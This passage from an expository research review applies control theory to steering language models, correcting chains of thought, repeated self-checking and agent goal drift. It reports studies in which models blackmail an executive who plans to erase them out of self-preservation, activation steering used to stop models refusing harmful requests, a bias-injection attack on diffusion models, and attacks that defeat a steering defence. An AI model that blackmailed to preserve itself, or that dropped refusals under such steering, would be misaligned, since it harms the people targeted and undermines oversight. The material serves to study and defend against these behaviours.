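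The comparison fits the layer-by-layer version of Mean-AcT better than Activation Addition. Activation Addition computes all its vectors from unsteered activations, so steering one layer doesn't change the vector for the next.

In one dimension, their equation for the average error ē at layer k is

ē(k+1) = A·(ē(k) − u(k)) + w

where A is the layer's average response to a small change and w is a disturbance. The disturbance arises because layers respond differently to different prompts. If A and w are constant, proportional control with gain K_p leaves an average error of

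w/(1 − A·(1 − K_p))

At K_p = 1, each push cancels the whole average error, but the next layer adds w again. An integral term, which accumulates past errors, can cancel w in advance. With many dimensions, it can cancel only the part of w that lies in directions the layer can produce.

Nguyen and colleagues plotted the error for a 150-layer model with random weights and for the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With proportional control alone, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term made the error fall far below zero before settling close to it, and adding the derivative term made this overshoot much smaller. The plots show only the part of the error along its original direction, so an error in another direction would not appear.

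The main benchmark measured how often a model continued prompts with toxic text:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Activation Addition | 3.96% | 5.57% |
| Mean-AcT, layer by layer | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| PID Steering | 0.51% | 0.72% |

Layer-by-layer Mean-AcT is the fairest baseline, because PID Steering adds its two terms to that method. Mean-AcT alone produced most of the reduction. The remaining gaps of 0.17 and 0.49 points are about as large as the variation between runs. PID Steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 53.1 to 51.3 on Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 on Llama.

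In a second test, the goal was to stop models from refusing harmful requests. PID Steering succeeded 0.3–5.8 percentage points more often than the plain difference of means on seven models. The test set was a fifth of the AdvBench collection, or about 100 prompts, so most of these gains amount to one or two prompts. The advantage was larger on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to keep refusing beyond its first few words, where PID Steering succeeded 34.8% of the time and the difference of means 11.9%.

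### What the proof covers

PID Steering measures its errors on training examples while fitting its vectors. The integral and derivative terms are then part of a fixed set of vectors, one for each layer. A new prompt does not change these vectors, so the method is open-loop by the definition used here. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. The rule for applying the vectors may still respond to the current activation, as ablation does, but that response does not come from the PID calculation.

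The average error can also be zero when individual errors are large. For example, it is zero if half the prompts end one unit above the target and half end one unit below it.

Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the integral term keeps the process stable contains a sign error. They bound the growth of the current and accumulated errors with a matrix whose rows are (q, Mh) and (1, 1), where q limits how much of the error a layer passes on after the proportional push, M limits how much a layer can stretch any vector, and h is the integral gain. They give the determinant as q + Mh, but it is q − Mh. With the correct sign, the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive h, so the bound can't establish stability.

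Their stated condition, q + Mh < 1, can even hold for an unstable process. Suppose every layer multiplies the error by −0.5. A proportional gain of 0.5 and an integral gain of 0.1 give q + Mh = 0.3, yet the error eventually grows by about 4% per layer because the negative response makes the integral term push the wrong way. The condition does ensure stability in one dimension if the response is constant and positive. Real layers may usually behave this way, since Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that the average errors at different layers point in similar directions. But the theorem then needs this as an extra assumption. Their proof for the full PID controller builds on the same result.

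The proof that the derivative term reduces overshoot has a different gap. It compares the two controllers at the step with the largest overshoot as if both had the same current and accumulated errors there. But the derivative term also changes the earlier steps, which is how it raised the peak in the example with k_i = 0.1.

Nguyen and colleagues approximate each layer as linear and treat the curvature this neglects as part of the disturbance. They argue that the curvature stays bounded because the controller keeps the errors bounded. For large errors this argument is circular, because the stability result already assumes a bounded disturbance.

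### Optimal control on the current run

Skifstad and colleagues do measure each run. At every layer, their method, A-LQR, reads how much of a target feature the last token's activation contains and computes

u = (β − v·z)·K·v

Here z is the activation, v is the feature's direction, β is the desired amount and K is a matrix of gains. The gains come from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared pushes. It calculates the gains backwards from the last layer, so each push accounts for the effect of later layers on it. Skifstad and colleagues compute K once from linear approximations of the layers, but recalculate the error β − v·z for every token.

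The table compares A-LQR to PID Steering and to an online PID controller that uses the same target as A-LQR. It shows the percentage of toxic outputs, followed by perplexity.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16%, 8.95 | 5.14%, 6.74 | 3.26%, 8.30 |
| PID Steering | 0.86%, 8.20 | 0.70%, 7.59 | 3.52%, 8.99 |
| Online PID | 0.80%, 11.68 | 0.66%, 8.10 | 0.60%, 8.17 |
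| A-LQR | 0.18%, 12.26 | 0.12%, 8.35 | 0.12%, 9.01 |

PID Steering did not consistently beat Mean-AcT here. Mean-AcT left less toxicity than PID Steering on Gemma (0.50%) and about the same on Llama (0.72%), while neither method worked on Qwen. Online measurement had a clear advantage only on Qwen. The two PID methods have different targets, so measurement may not fully explain that advantage.

A-LQR reduced toxicity the most on all three models, but it raised perplexity on Gemma. It can also reduce general ability. When Skifstad and colleagues used it to make Qwen 2.5 14B more truthful, the combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 53.2 to 76.3, but its MMLU score fell from 78.8 to 71.7.

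A theorem by Skifstad and colleagues bounds how far the activations stray from a reference path through the layers. The bound sums the initial deviation, the error from treating nonlinear layers as linear, and the error from using average activations as the reference, which no single run follows exactly. These contributions shrink across layers only if the steered process contracts strongly enough. The theorem also requires smooth layers and a known limit on their curvature. The researchers estimated that limit from sampled runs of Gemma 2 2B, and ten test runs stayed within the resulting bound. This supports the approximation, but another prompt could still exceed the bound.

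The linear approximation is probably least accurate in the middle of the network. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a middle layer's responses to related prompts scored about 0.5, while early and late layers scored about 0.8 even for unrelated prompts.

### Feedback from one generation step to the next

A-LQR applies feedback across layers and starts again at each token. By contrast, the gate with a running average that Eshraghi and colleagues propose links one token to the next, because it sets the probability of a push from both the current error and that average. For its analysis, they assume that alignment follows nearly the same equation as the example above:

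alignment(t+1) = φ·alignment(t) + (1 − φ)·b + g·m(t) + noise

Here φ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the unsteered level, g is the effect of a push, and m(t) is the gate (1 or 0). If κ_p and κ_i are the gains on the current and averaged errors, and the average gives the newest error a weight of β, the loop is stable when

0 ≤ φ − g·κ_p < 1 and 0 ≤ g·κ_i < (2 − β)·(1 + φ − g·κ_p)/β

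Old errors gradually lose weight in the running average. Under a constant error, the average settles at that error instead of growing, so in the long run it acts like extra proportional gain. It therefore reduces the steady-state error without removing it. In the example with a = 0.9, adding a running-average term with a gain of 0.5 to a proportional gain of 0.5 would lower the remaining error from 0.167 to 0.1/1.1, or 0.091. Noise and the random choice of tokens keep individual runs moving around that level.

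The clearest test of feedback is in text diffusion, where the model predicts a masked token many times before the sampler commits to it. In *Noise Out, Bias In*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that steers a model towards a biased answer when the correct response is to abstain. After each denoising step, a controller with proportional and integral terms measures the probability of the biased answer and uses it to set the next intervention.

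With feedback, the model chose the target answer more often than the opposing one by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points under a constant push of the same average strength. Feedback also produced fewer invalid outputs (7.8% compared with 20.8%). A controller that acted across layers instead of denoising steps reached only 3.1 points, though it also used a different steering direction.

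The feedback and constant pushes had the same average strength, so this is good evidence that the measurements themselves helped. The constant push was too weak for some questions and strong enough to break the output on others. Hashmi and colleagues found that feedback works better than a tuned constant push only when no single strength suits every example, and works worse otherwise.

### Barriers instead of targets

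A controller can also leave the state alone until it approaches a forbidden region. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, train a small network to compute a score b(h) from an activation h, where a score of zero or more means safe. If u is the movement from one token's activation to the next, their method makes the smallest change to u that satisfies

∇b(h)·u + α·b(h) ≥ 0

The first term estimates how fast the score is changing. When b is positive, the score may fall by at most a fraction α of its value per step, so the state slows down as it approaches the boundary. When b is negative, the score must rise by at least a fraction α of the shortfall per step. At the default α of 0.01, the condition alone would allow a violation to take about 69 tokens to halve.

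The measured effect was much stronger than this minimum. Across nine kinds of attack, the average rate of harmful responses from Ministral-8B fell from 51.2% to 0.8%, while the closest earlier method lowered it to 23.9%. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell by less than two points.

The theorem assumes that the score is smooth and that a simple local model describes how activations change from one token to the next. It covers activations, and Tran and colleagues state that it offers no strict guarantee about the text. It also depends on whether the learned score separates safe activations from unsafe ones. They label every token of a harmful response as unsafe in their training data, including harmless opening words, so the score is trained on imprecise labels.

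### Delay, poor sensors and limited pushes

Delay lowers the highest safe gain. The proportional controller above reacts to the latest state. If its measurement is one step older, the process becomes

s(t+1) = a·s(t) + k·(r − s(t−1))

With the delay, the state settles only if the gain k is below 1, down from 1.9 without it. A gain of 1.5 now makes the state diverge. With a gain of 0.5, the state still settles at 0.833, but it first rises to 1.105. The same gain caused no overshoot without the delay. Averaging recent measurements to reduce noise has a similar drawback, because the average responds late to a change.

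Text diffusion also limits how long a controller has to correct an error. In Hashmi and colleagues' experiment, the controller could no longer affect the answer once the sampler had fixed the answer's token. A proof that the error eventually disappears is of little use if the sampler fixes the token first.

A poor sensor can make a controller settle at the wrong value or diverge. If every reading is 0.2 too high and the target is 1, an integral term brings the state to 0.8 and holds it there, because the measured error is then zero. If the sensor overstates the state by 30%, a gain of 1.5 acts like 1.95 and the process diverges. Feedback Guidance has a similar weakness when the model's own prediction is wrong.

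The learned score in BarrierSteer is also a sensor, and an attacker can search for inputs that receive the wrong score. On Gemma 2 9B, BarrierSteer stopped all nine standard attacks, but an attack optimised against the defended model still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% without the defence. Weak corrections may explain some of these failures. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of such attacks from 24.8% to 2.7%, but it also raised refusals on a test of harmless requests from 29.4% to 76.9% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8%.

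An actuator saturates when it reaches its maximum push. In the running example, holding the state at 1 takes a push of 0.1. If the largest possible push is 0.08, the state can't settle above 0.8 at any gain. An integral term makes this worse because it keeps accumulating the error it can't remove, a problem known as wind-up. With k = 0.5 and k_i = 0.05, the accumulated error reaches about 18 after 50 steps. If the target then drops to 0.5, the controller keeps pushing upwards at full strength for another 45 steps.

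Hashmi and colleagues limit the strength of their pushes. To prevent wind-up, they leave the accumulated error unchanged whenever the push computed by the controller falls outside the limits. Eshraghi and colleagues' controller has a built-in limit because the probability of a push can't exceed 1. Once every token receives a push, a larger error can't produce a stronger response. Their stability result holds only while the probability stays strictly between 0 and 1.

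In a process that amplifies disturbances, a limit on the size of each push can also make recovery impossible. If a = 1.1 and the target is 0, an uncorrected displacement grows by 10% at each step. A maximum push of 0.08 can shrink the displacement only while it is below 0.8.

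## Do corrections to written reasoning last, and does repeating them help?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each new sentence depends on the ones before it, so the chain is part of the state, and people can intervene by editing the text instead of the activations. A single edit rarely changes the final answer, because the model writes out again an idea the edit removed, or the rest of the chain already contains it. People can also ask a model to check its finished answer. One check often helps a model that makes many mistakes, but later checks usually add little, and checking may make a model that is usually right less accurate.

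### Ideas that return after deletion

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to remove an idea from a chain of thought. In their main test, a model acts as a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive will erase it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair, and in some runs it threatens to expose him. From each of four open reasoning models, they collected 20 chains that led to blackmail.

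To test a sentence, the researchers cut the chain just before it and let the model write a new continuation. They then searched the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If it was close enough, they resampled from there, repeating the process until no close match appeared. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it lasts. Sentences about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", lasted only about one to four rounds and were the least resilient of six kinds in every model.

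Deleting a sentence once can understate its influence. Suppose a model blackmails in 80% of runs that contain an idea and in 20% of runs that don't, and the idea returns in 70% of continuations after someone deletes it. The blackmail rate after one deletion is then 0.7·80% + 0.3·20% = 62%. The deletion lowers the rate by only 18 percentage points, although the rates with and without the idea differ by 60 points.

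When Macar and colleagues replaced a sentence once and compared the outcomes, all six kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only the continuations in which the replaced sentence's idea never returned, sentences that laid out a plan had a clearly larger effect, while sentences about survival had an effect close to zero. They conclude that the survival sentences do not drive the blackmail.

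This measure partly produces the result for plans, because it selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A chain that never mentions a plan to blackmail someone is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason the plan is missing. The result for survival sentences is more convincing, since their effect stayed small despite this selection.

### Edits that the model would not have written

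Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other models or the same model's other chains had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model produced at the point of insertion, which the experimenters selected for their meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 11% of these sentences and after 25–28% of the others.

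This advantage may not extend to other tasks. On math problems, the model ignored 32% of its own sentences but only 9% of the handwritten ones. A correction to a calculation may depend less on context than an objection to a plan does.

An influence that acts throughout the reasoning can accumulate in the text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a version of Qwen 14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They took 40 reasoning chains that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, copied the first part of each into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint is written only once, but the model reads it at every token, and its effect on the text remains after the hint is removed.

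### Recovery from corrupted steps

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how well nine open reasoning models recover from damage to their reasoning. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine models had solved. They cut each model's own chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, made one of seven edits and had the model generate eight continuations. They counted a recovery if at least five of the eight reached the right answer.

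Most models recovered from nearly every edit. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. Recovery can be expensive, however, as the change in the length of the reasoning shows:

| Edit | Median of nine models | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | +8% | +14% |
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | −37% | −44% | −37% |
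| Random characters in one step | +18% | +6% | +111% |
| Unrelated Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +167% | +665% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +16% | +32% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | +18% | +66% |
| Start of an unrelated chain | +35% | +35% | +146% |

The averages are higher than these medians because one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after another model's correct step. Its extra length is therefore not due only to repairing errors.

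Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although it was supposed to preserve the content. This is probably because it removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Sentences expressing doubt made up 15% of unedited chains and became more common for about five sentences after most other edits. They made up only 7% of paraphrased chains and 8% of the text the model wrote afterwards. The model kept this confident style, although it usually didn't carry forward the content of a wrong step. But the paraphrase changed every step up to the cut and the other edits changed only one, so the amount of edited text may also matter. Some paraphrases also lost content, since an automatic judge found that 7–8% of those in mathematics and logic were not fully equivalent to the original.

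Adding one word can restore some of this doubt. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" directly after each edit. When the edit inserted the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning at the 10% point, recovery rose by 20.5 percentage points. Recovery from a wrong step rose by less than one point, but most models already recovered from wrong steps without the added word.

### One wrong step or five

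The same study directly compares single and repeated interventions. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted one to five wrong steps from the 30% point onward, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The last column of the table shows the expected accuracy after five wrong steps if each independently caused as many failures as the first.

| Model | 1 wrong step | 3 wrong steps | 5 wrong steps | Expected after 5 |
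|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% | 74.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% | 10.2% |

In the three stronger models, the damage accumulates about as fast as five separate risks would, with no sign that recovering from one wrong step makes the next harder to handle. The two weaker models do much better than expected, probably because some of their failures after one wrong step are on problems they would have failed anyway. Those failures would not multiply with the number of edits.

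Under continued activation steering, by contrast, even Llama-3.3-70B rarely recovered. A wrong step stays in the text, but unlike with steering, nothing pushes the model towards the error while it writes the next paragraph.

### Redundant chains

Edits can fail to change the answer even when the model cannot rewrite the later steps. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, changed one step of a mathematical solution and kept all the later steps. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it or replaced its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these edits meaningfully changed how often the model gave the right answer. They attribute this to redundancy in the chain, which often states or implies the same result several times.

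They also removed steps from each chain, as long as the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. They first cut everything after the point where the chain was sufficient for the answer. Of what remained, the model needed 18–31% on average, depending on the model and test. Trying removals in random order left 22–33%, so the choice of which steps to try first made only a modest difference.

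Deleting a step can therefore be harmless because the remaining text makes up for it or because the model writes the step again. Nikankin and colleagues isolated the first possibility by keeping the later text, whereas Macar and colleagues let the model regenerate it. Like von Recum and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues started from correct chains, so both sets of results concern resistance to damage. If a mistake appears several times in a chain, the same redundancy could preserve it even after one occurrence is corrected.

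### An equation for repeated checking

Checking a finished answer allows the model to replace all of it. Let p(t) be the share of questions that a model answers correctly after t checks. Suppose that each check mends a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability e. The right answers after the next check are the ones that survive it plus the ones it mends:

p(t+1) = p(t)·(1 − e) + (1 − p(t))·c

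Collecting the terms in p(t) gives

p(t+1) = (1 − c − e)·p(t) + c

Setting p(t+1) equal to p(t) gives the fixed point p* = c/(c + e). Each check multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − c − e, so this is the earlier linear process under a constant push. With c = 0.3 and e = 0.1, accuracy approaches 0.75 from any starting point:

| Initial accuracy | After one check | After two | After three | Limit |
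|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.696 | 0.75 |

The same check can help a weak model and harm a strong one. A check improves accuracy only if c/e is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy before the check, c is the probability that the check corrects a wrong answer, and e is the probability that it makes a right answer wrong. If the model is right half the time, c only has to be greater than e. At 90% accuracy, c has to be more than nine times e, and at 99%, more than 99 times e.

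If c + e exceeds 1, the multiplier is negative and accuracy oscillates. This could happen on yes-or-no questions if a model changes its answer whenever someone questions it. With c = e = 0.9, accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.18 and then rises to 0.756.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the solution in an equivalent form, Acc(t) = Upp − α^t·(Upp − Acc(0)), where Upp corresponds to p* and α to 1 − c − e. Both versions treat c and e as constant, but in practice c may fall from one check to the next because the easiest mistakes are corrected first.

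### Measured rates of mending and spoiling

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for one check without outside information, using GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether correlations imply a cause). The limit in the table, c/(c + e), is projected from that one check and assumes the rates stay constant.

| Model and test | Before | After | c | e | Projected limit |
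|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 71.5% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 92.2% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus mends and spoils answers at similar rates on both of its tests. It gains 7.3 points on Corr2Cause, where it starts far below its limit, and nothing on GSM8K, where it starts slightly above it. (On GSM8K, about half of its first attempts reached the token limit before the reasoning was complete, so these rates may not hold for unrestricted reasoning.)

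The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B probably overstates the value of checking. Its initial score of 17.4% is far below the 68.5% that the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored on GSM8K in the cache-steering experiments. The prompt or length limit may have hurt the first attempt, in which case the check was partly a second chance to solve the problem.

A single check lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The wording of the request also affects the results. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request did the least harm. When requests to change the answer were more forceful, the increase in right answers spoiled was larger than the increase in wrong answers corrected.

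### More than one round

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested repeated correction on three older models, using 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The last column shows the share of errors that three rounds would correct, 1 − (1 − c)³, if each round corrected the same share c of the remaining errors as a single attempt.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Errors mended, one attempt | Up to three rounds | Expected |
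|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 26.8% | 67.9% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 29.1% | 60.8% | 64% |

A constant c roughly fits the two weaker models but not DeepSeek-Chat, which stopped improving after the first round. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation mistakes accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. DeepSeek-Chat more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. However, the models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek-Chat made only 30.

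Li tested only answers that were wrong to begin with, so the experiment doesn't measure e. For GPT-3.5, three rounds corrected 114 answers, and making 34% of its right answers wrong would have cancelled that gain. DeepSeek-Chat corrected six answers, so the same would have happened if 1.3% of its 470 right answers had become wrong.

In newer experiments, most of the benefit also came in the first round. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B went through up to three rounds of revision on six tests. When every revision replaced the previous answer, Qwen3-4B kept improving slowly, while Qwen3-8B peaked at the second round. When a rule decided whether to accept each revision, rounds after the first brought no further gain. In *LUCID* (2026), a model judged whether steps in a chain of reasoning were sound. One round of checking its judgements raised their accuracy from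 84.3% to 85.3%, and a second round raised it no further.

The equation predicts that gains will shrink, because each is 1 − c − e times the one before. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that factor is 0.48, so a second check should add about half as much as the first. If gains stop abruptly instead, that suggests the model cannot fix the errors that remain. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revisions after the first added almost no information, in runs of up to five passes. Telling the models whether their first answer was right, without revealing the correct one, raised accuracy over ordinary self-reflection by 7.4 points for GPT-4o but only 1.1 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Knowing that an answer was wrong therefore did little to help DeepSeek-R1 find the right one.

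Repeated checking can also be worse than starting again. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B gradually fell as it refined its answers, while a majority vote among independent answers steadily improved. The refining model reads its earlier drafts in every round, so a mistake in one draft can influence all the later ones. Independent answers avoid this because they are written without the drafts. According to *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), reviewers who saw questions and answers from earlier rounds began to evaluate the discussion instead of examining the original work independently.

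Voting can also make refinement safer. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) revises several answers to each question and then takes the most common result. If a revision spoils one answer but not the others, the vote can still be right, so accuracy doesn't have to fall even when revisions do more harm than good on average.

### Rollback and the decision to stop

A correction loop can keep its earlier answers and return to one of them if a revision seems worse. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built such a loop around GPT-4. After each revision, it computes an error score from 0 to 1:

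s = 0.4·(disagreement) + 0.35·(lack of confidence) + 0.25·(failed logic check)

Disagreement is the share of five independently generated solutions that differ from their majority answer. Lack of confidence depends on the model's least confident step, and the last term is 1 if any step fails to follow from the one before. The loop gives the model the type and location of the error to fix. It stops when the score changes by less than 0.05 or after three rounds. If the score rises by more than 0.1, the loop restores the previous version. If the answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, the loop uses the version with the lowest score.

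Wu and colleagues use the same thresholds to define three measures. Convergence is the share of tasks in which the score settles, overshoot is the share in which it rises by more than 0.1 at least once, and oscillation is the share in which the answer changes and then changes back. They tested the loop on 440 reasoning tasks, most of which contained a planted error.

| Method | Accuracy | Convergence | Overshoot | Oscillation |
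|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – | – | – |
| Request to reconsider | 61.2% | 48.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Majority of five answers | 67.5% | – | – | – |
| Chain-of-Verification, an earlier method | 73.6% | 71.4% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 81.2% | 8.2% | 3.6% |
| CyberCorrect without rollback | 77.1% | – | 15.6% | 4.2% |

Rollback nearly halved overshoot but added only 2.7 points of accuracy, whereas removing the error detector lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. Additional rounds also had diminishing returns here, with accuracies of 73.4%, 78.2%, 79.8% and 79.6% when the maximum was one, two, three and four rounds. The full method needs 14.7 model calls per task, compared with 6.2 for Chain-of-Verification, although a version that used 7.3 calls reached 77.9%.

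The three measures track the loop's score or its changes of answer, not whether the answer is right, so a model that confidently repeats the same mistake counts as converging. Overshoot does not mean movement past a target here, since the score can rise while a wrong answer stays wrong. The disagreement term, as Wu and colleagues define it, is a particularly weak sensor because it does not compare the current answer with the majority. If five new solutions agree with each other but contradict the current answer, the term is zero. Wu and colleagues describe control theory as a vocabulary for designing the loop and offer no proof of stability.

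The equation for repeated checking shows how much a sensor's accuracy matters. Suppose rollback reverses half of the spoiled answers but also a tenth of the mended ones. With the earlier rates, e falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and c from 0.3 to 0.27, which raises the limit from 0.75 to 0.84. A model that starts at 0.9 still gets worse. If rollback reversed 80% of the spoiled answers and the same tenth of the mended ones, the limit would be 0.93 and the model would improve slightly.

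When a verifier is too noisy to show whether repairs help, the method in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) defaults to keeping the best version so far. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) considers when to stop, given that each round adds roughly the same cost but a smaller gain. In its experiments, a stopping rule with one optimised threshold consistently outperformed a fixed number of rounds.

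A controller can also decide whether to ask for a check. Zhang trained a gate to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the records do not establish that every evaluation was independent of the training. The gate can also skip useful checks. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, checking every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%.

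## Do repeated reminders keep a conversation or an agent on its goal?

Reminders usually slow an agent's drift from its goal but rarely stop it. There is little evidence that more reminders help more, and for some agents a reminder at every step makes behaviour worse. A reminder's content seems to matter more than its exact timing.

### Measuring goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions as a run goes on. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and each stock served only one of these goals. Emails and news articles then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the model to change. The drift score compares the model's purchases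 with those in a run without this pressure:

drift = (share of budget spent on goal-aligned stocks, no pressure) − (same share, with pressure)

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues set negative scores to zero before averaging over 20 runs, so random variation alone can produce a small positive average.

Under a plain system prompt, the models scored 0.51–0.93 when their goal was profit and 0.25–0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the model to ignore the other goal completely, significantly reduced drift in every case. That prompt is still a single instruction, so more forceful wording can prevent some of the drift that people expect reminders to prevent.

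The models did worse when they had to return to a goal after a detour. In another test, they had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps and then go back to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, even after detours of more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The models were worse at selling the stocks they had bought during the detour than at choosing new ones.

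Arike and colleagues then tested whether the detour causes drift by putting more text between the system prompt and the decision. When they replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly all cases. When they instead replaced the model's own messages and tool use with random sentences, drift rose with the number of such examples. They conclude that models copy patterns in the transcript, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a reminder that only puts the goal closer to the end of the text does not address the main cause of drift.

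### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. Their score depends on the current portfolio, so it can return to zero if an agent recovers.

The result changed when a new model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. After a 32-step detour by GPT-4o mini, only GPT-5.1 returned within ten steps. Many of the other models named the right goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old stocks. The new models had inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, so not all of this drift comes from the text. In a simulated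 emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered.

Menon and colleagues also replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 steps, so the model read the new goal before every later action. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning still consistently pursued profit. Sonnet with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched. The emails and news in this phase also contained arguments for profit, so the old transcript was not the only influence favoring the old goal.

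### Reminders and the drift-equilibrium model

These experiments did not test reminders, but in *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) did. They argue that drift settles at a stable level, which reminders can lower. They used GPT-4.1 as the reference for staying on goal. At each turn, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a test model's next-token probabilities and GPT-4.1's, which is zero when the two are identical.

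In an eight-turn writing task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a more casual style. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6. In a second task, the model played an airline or shop customer with a fixed goal, and reminders at turns 4 and 7 restated that goal. The table shows averages over the customer conversations. Another model rated how well each reply fitted the goal, from 1 to 5.

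| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, two reminders | Judge's score, no reminders | Judge's score, two reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The reminders helped all three models, though divergence from GPT-4.1 sometimes rose again afterwards. The judge's scores are better evidence than divergence, because a model can differ from GPT-4.1 and still pursue the right goal.

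To explain why drift stays bounded, Dongre and colleagues propose the recurrence

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

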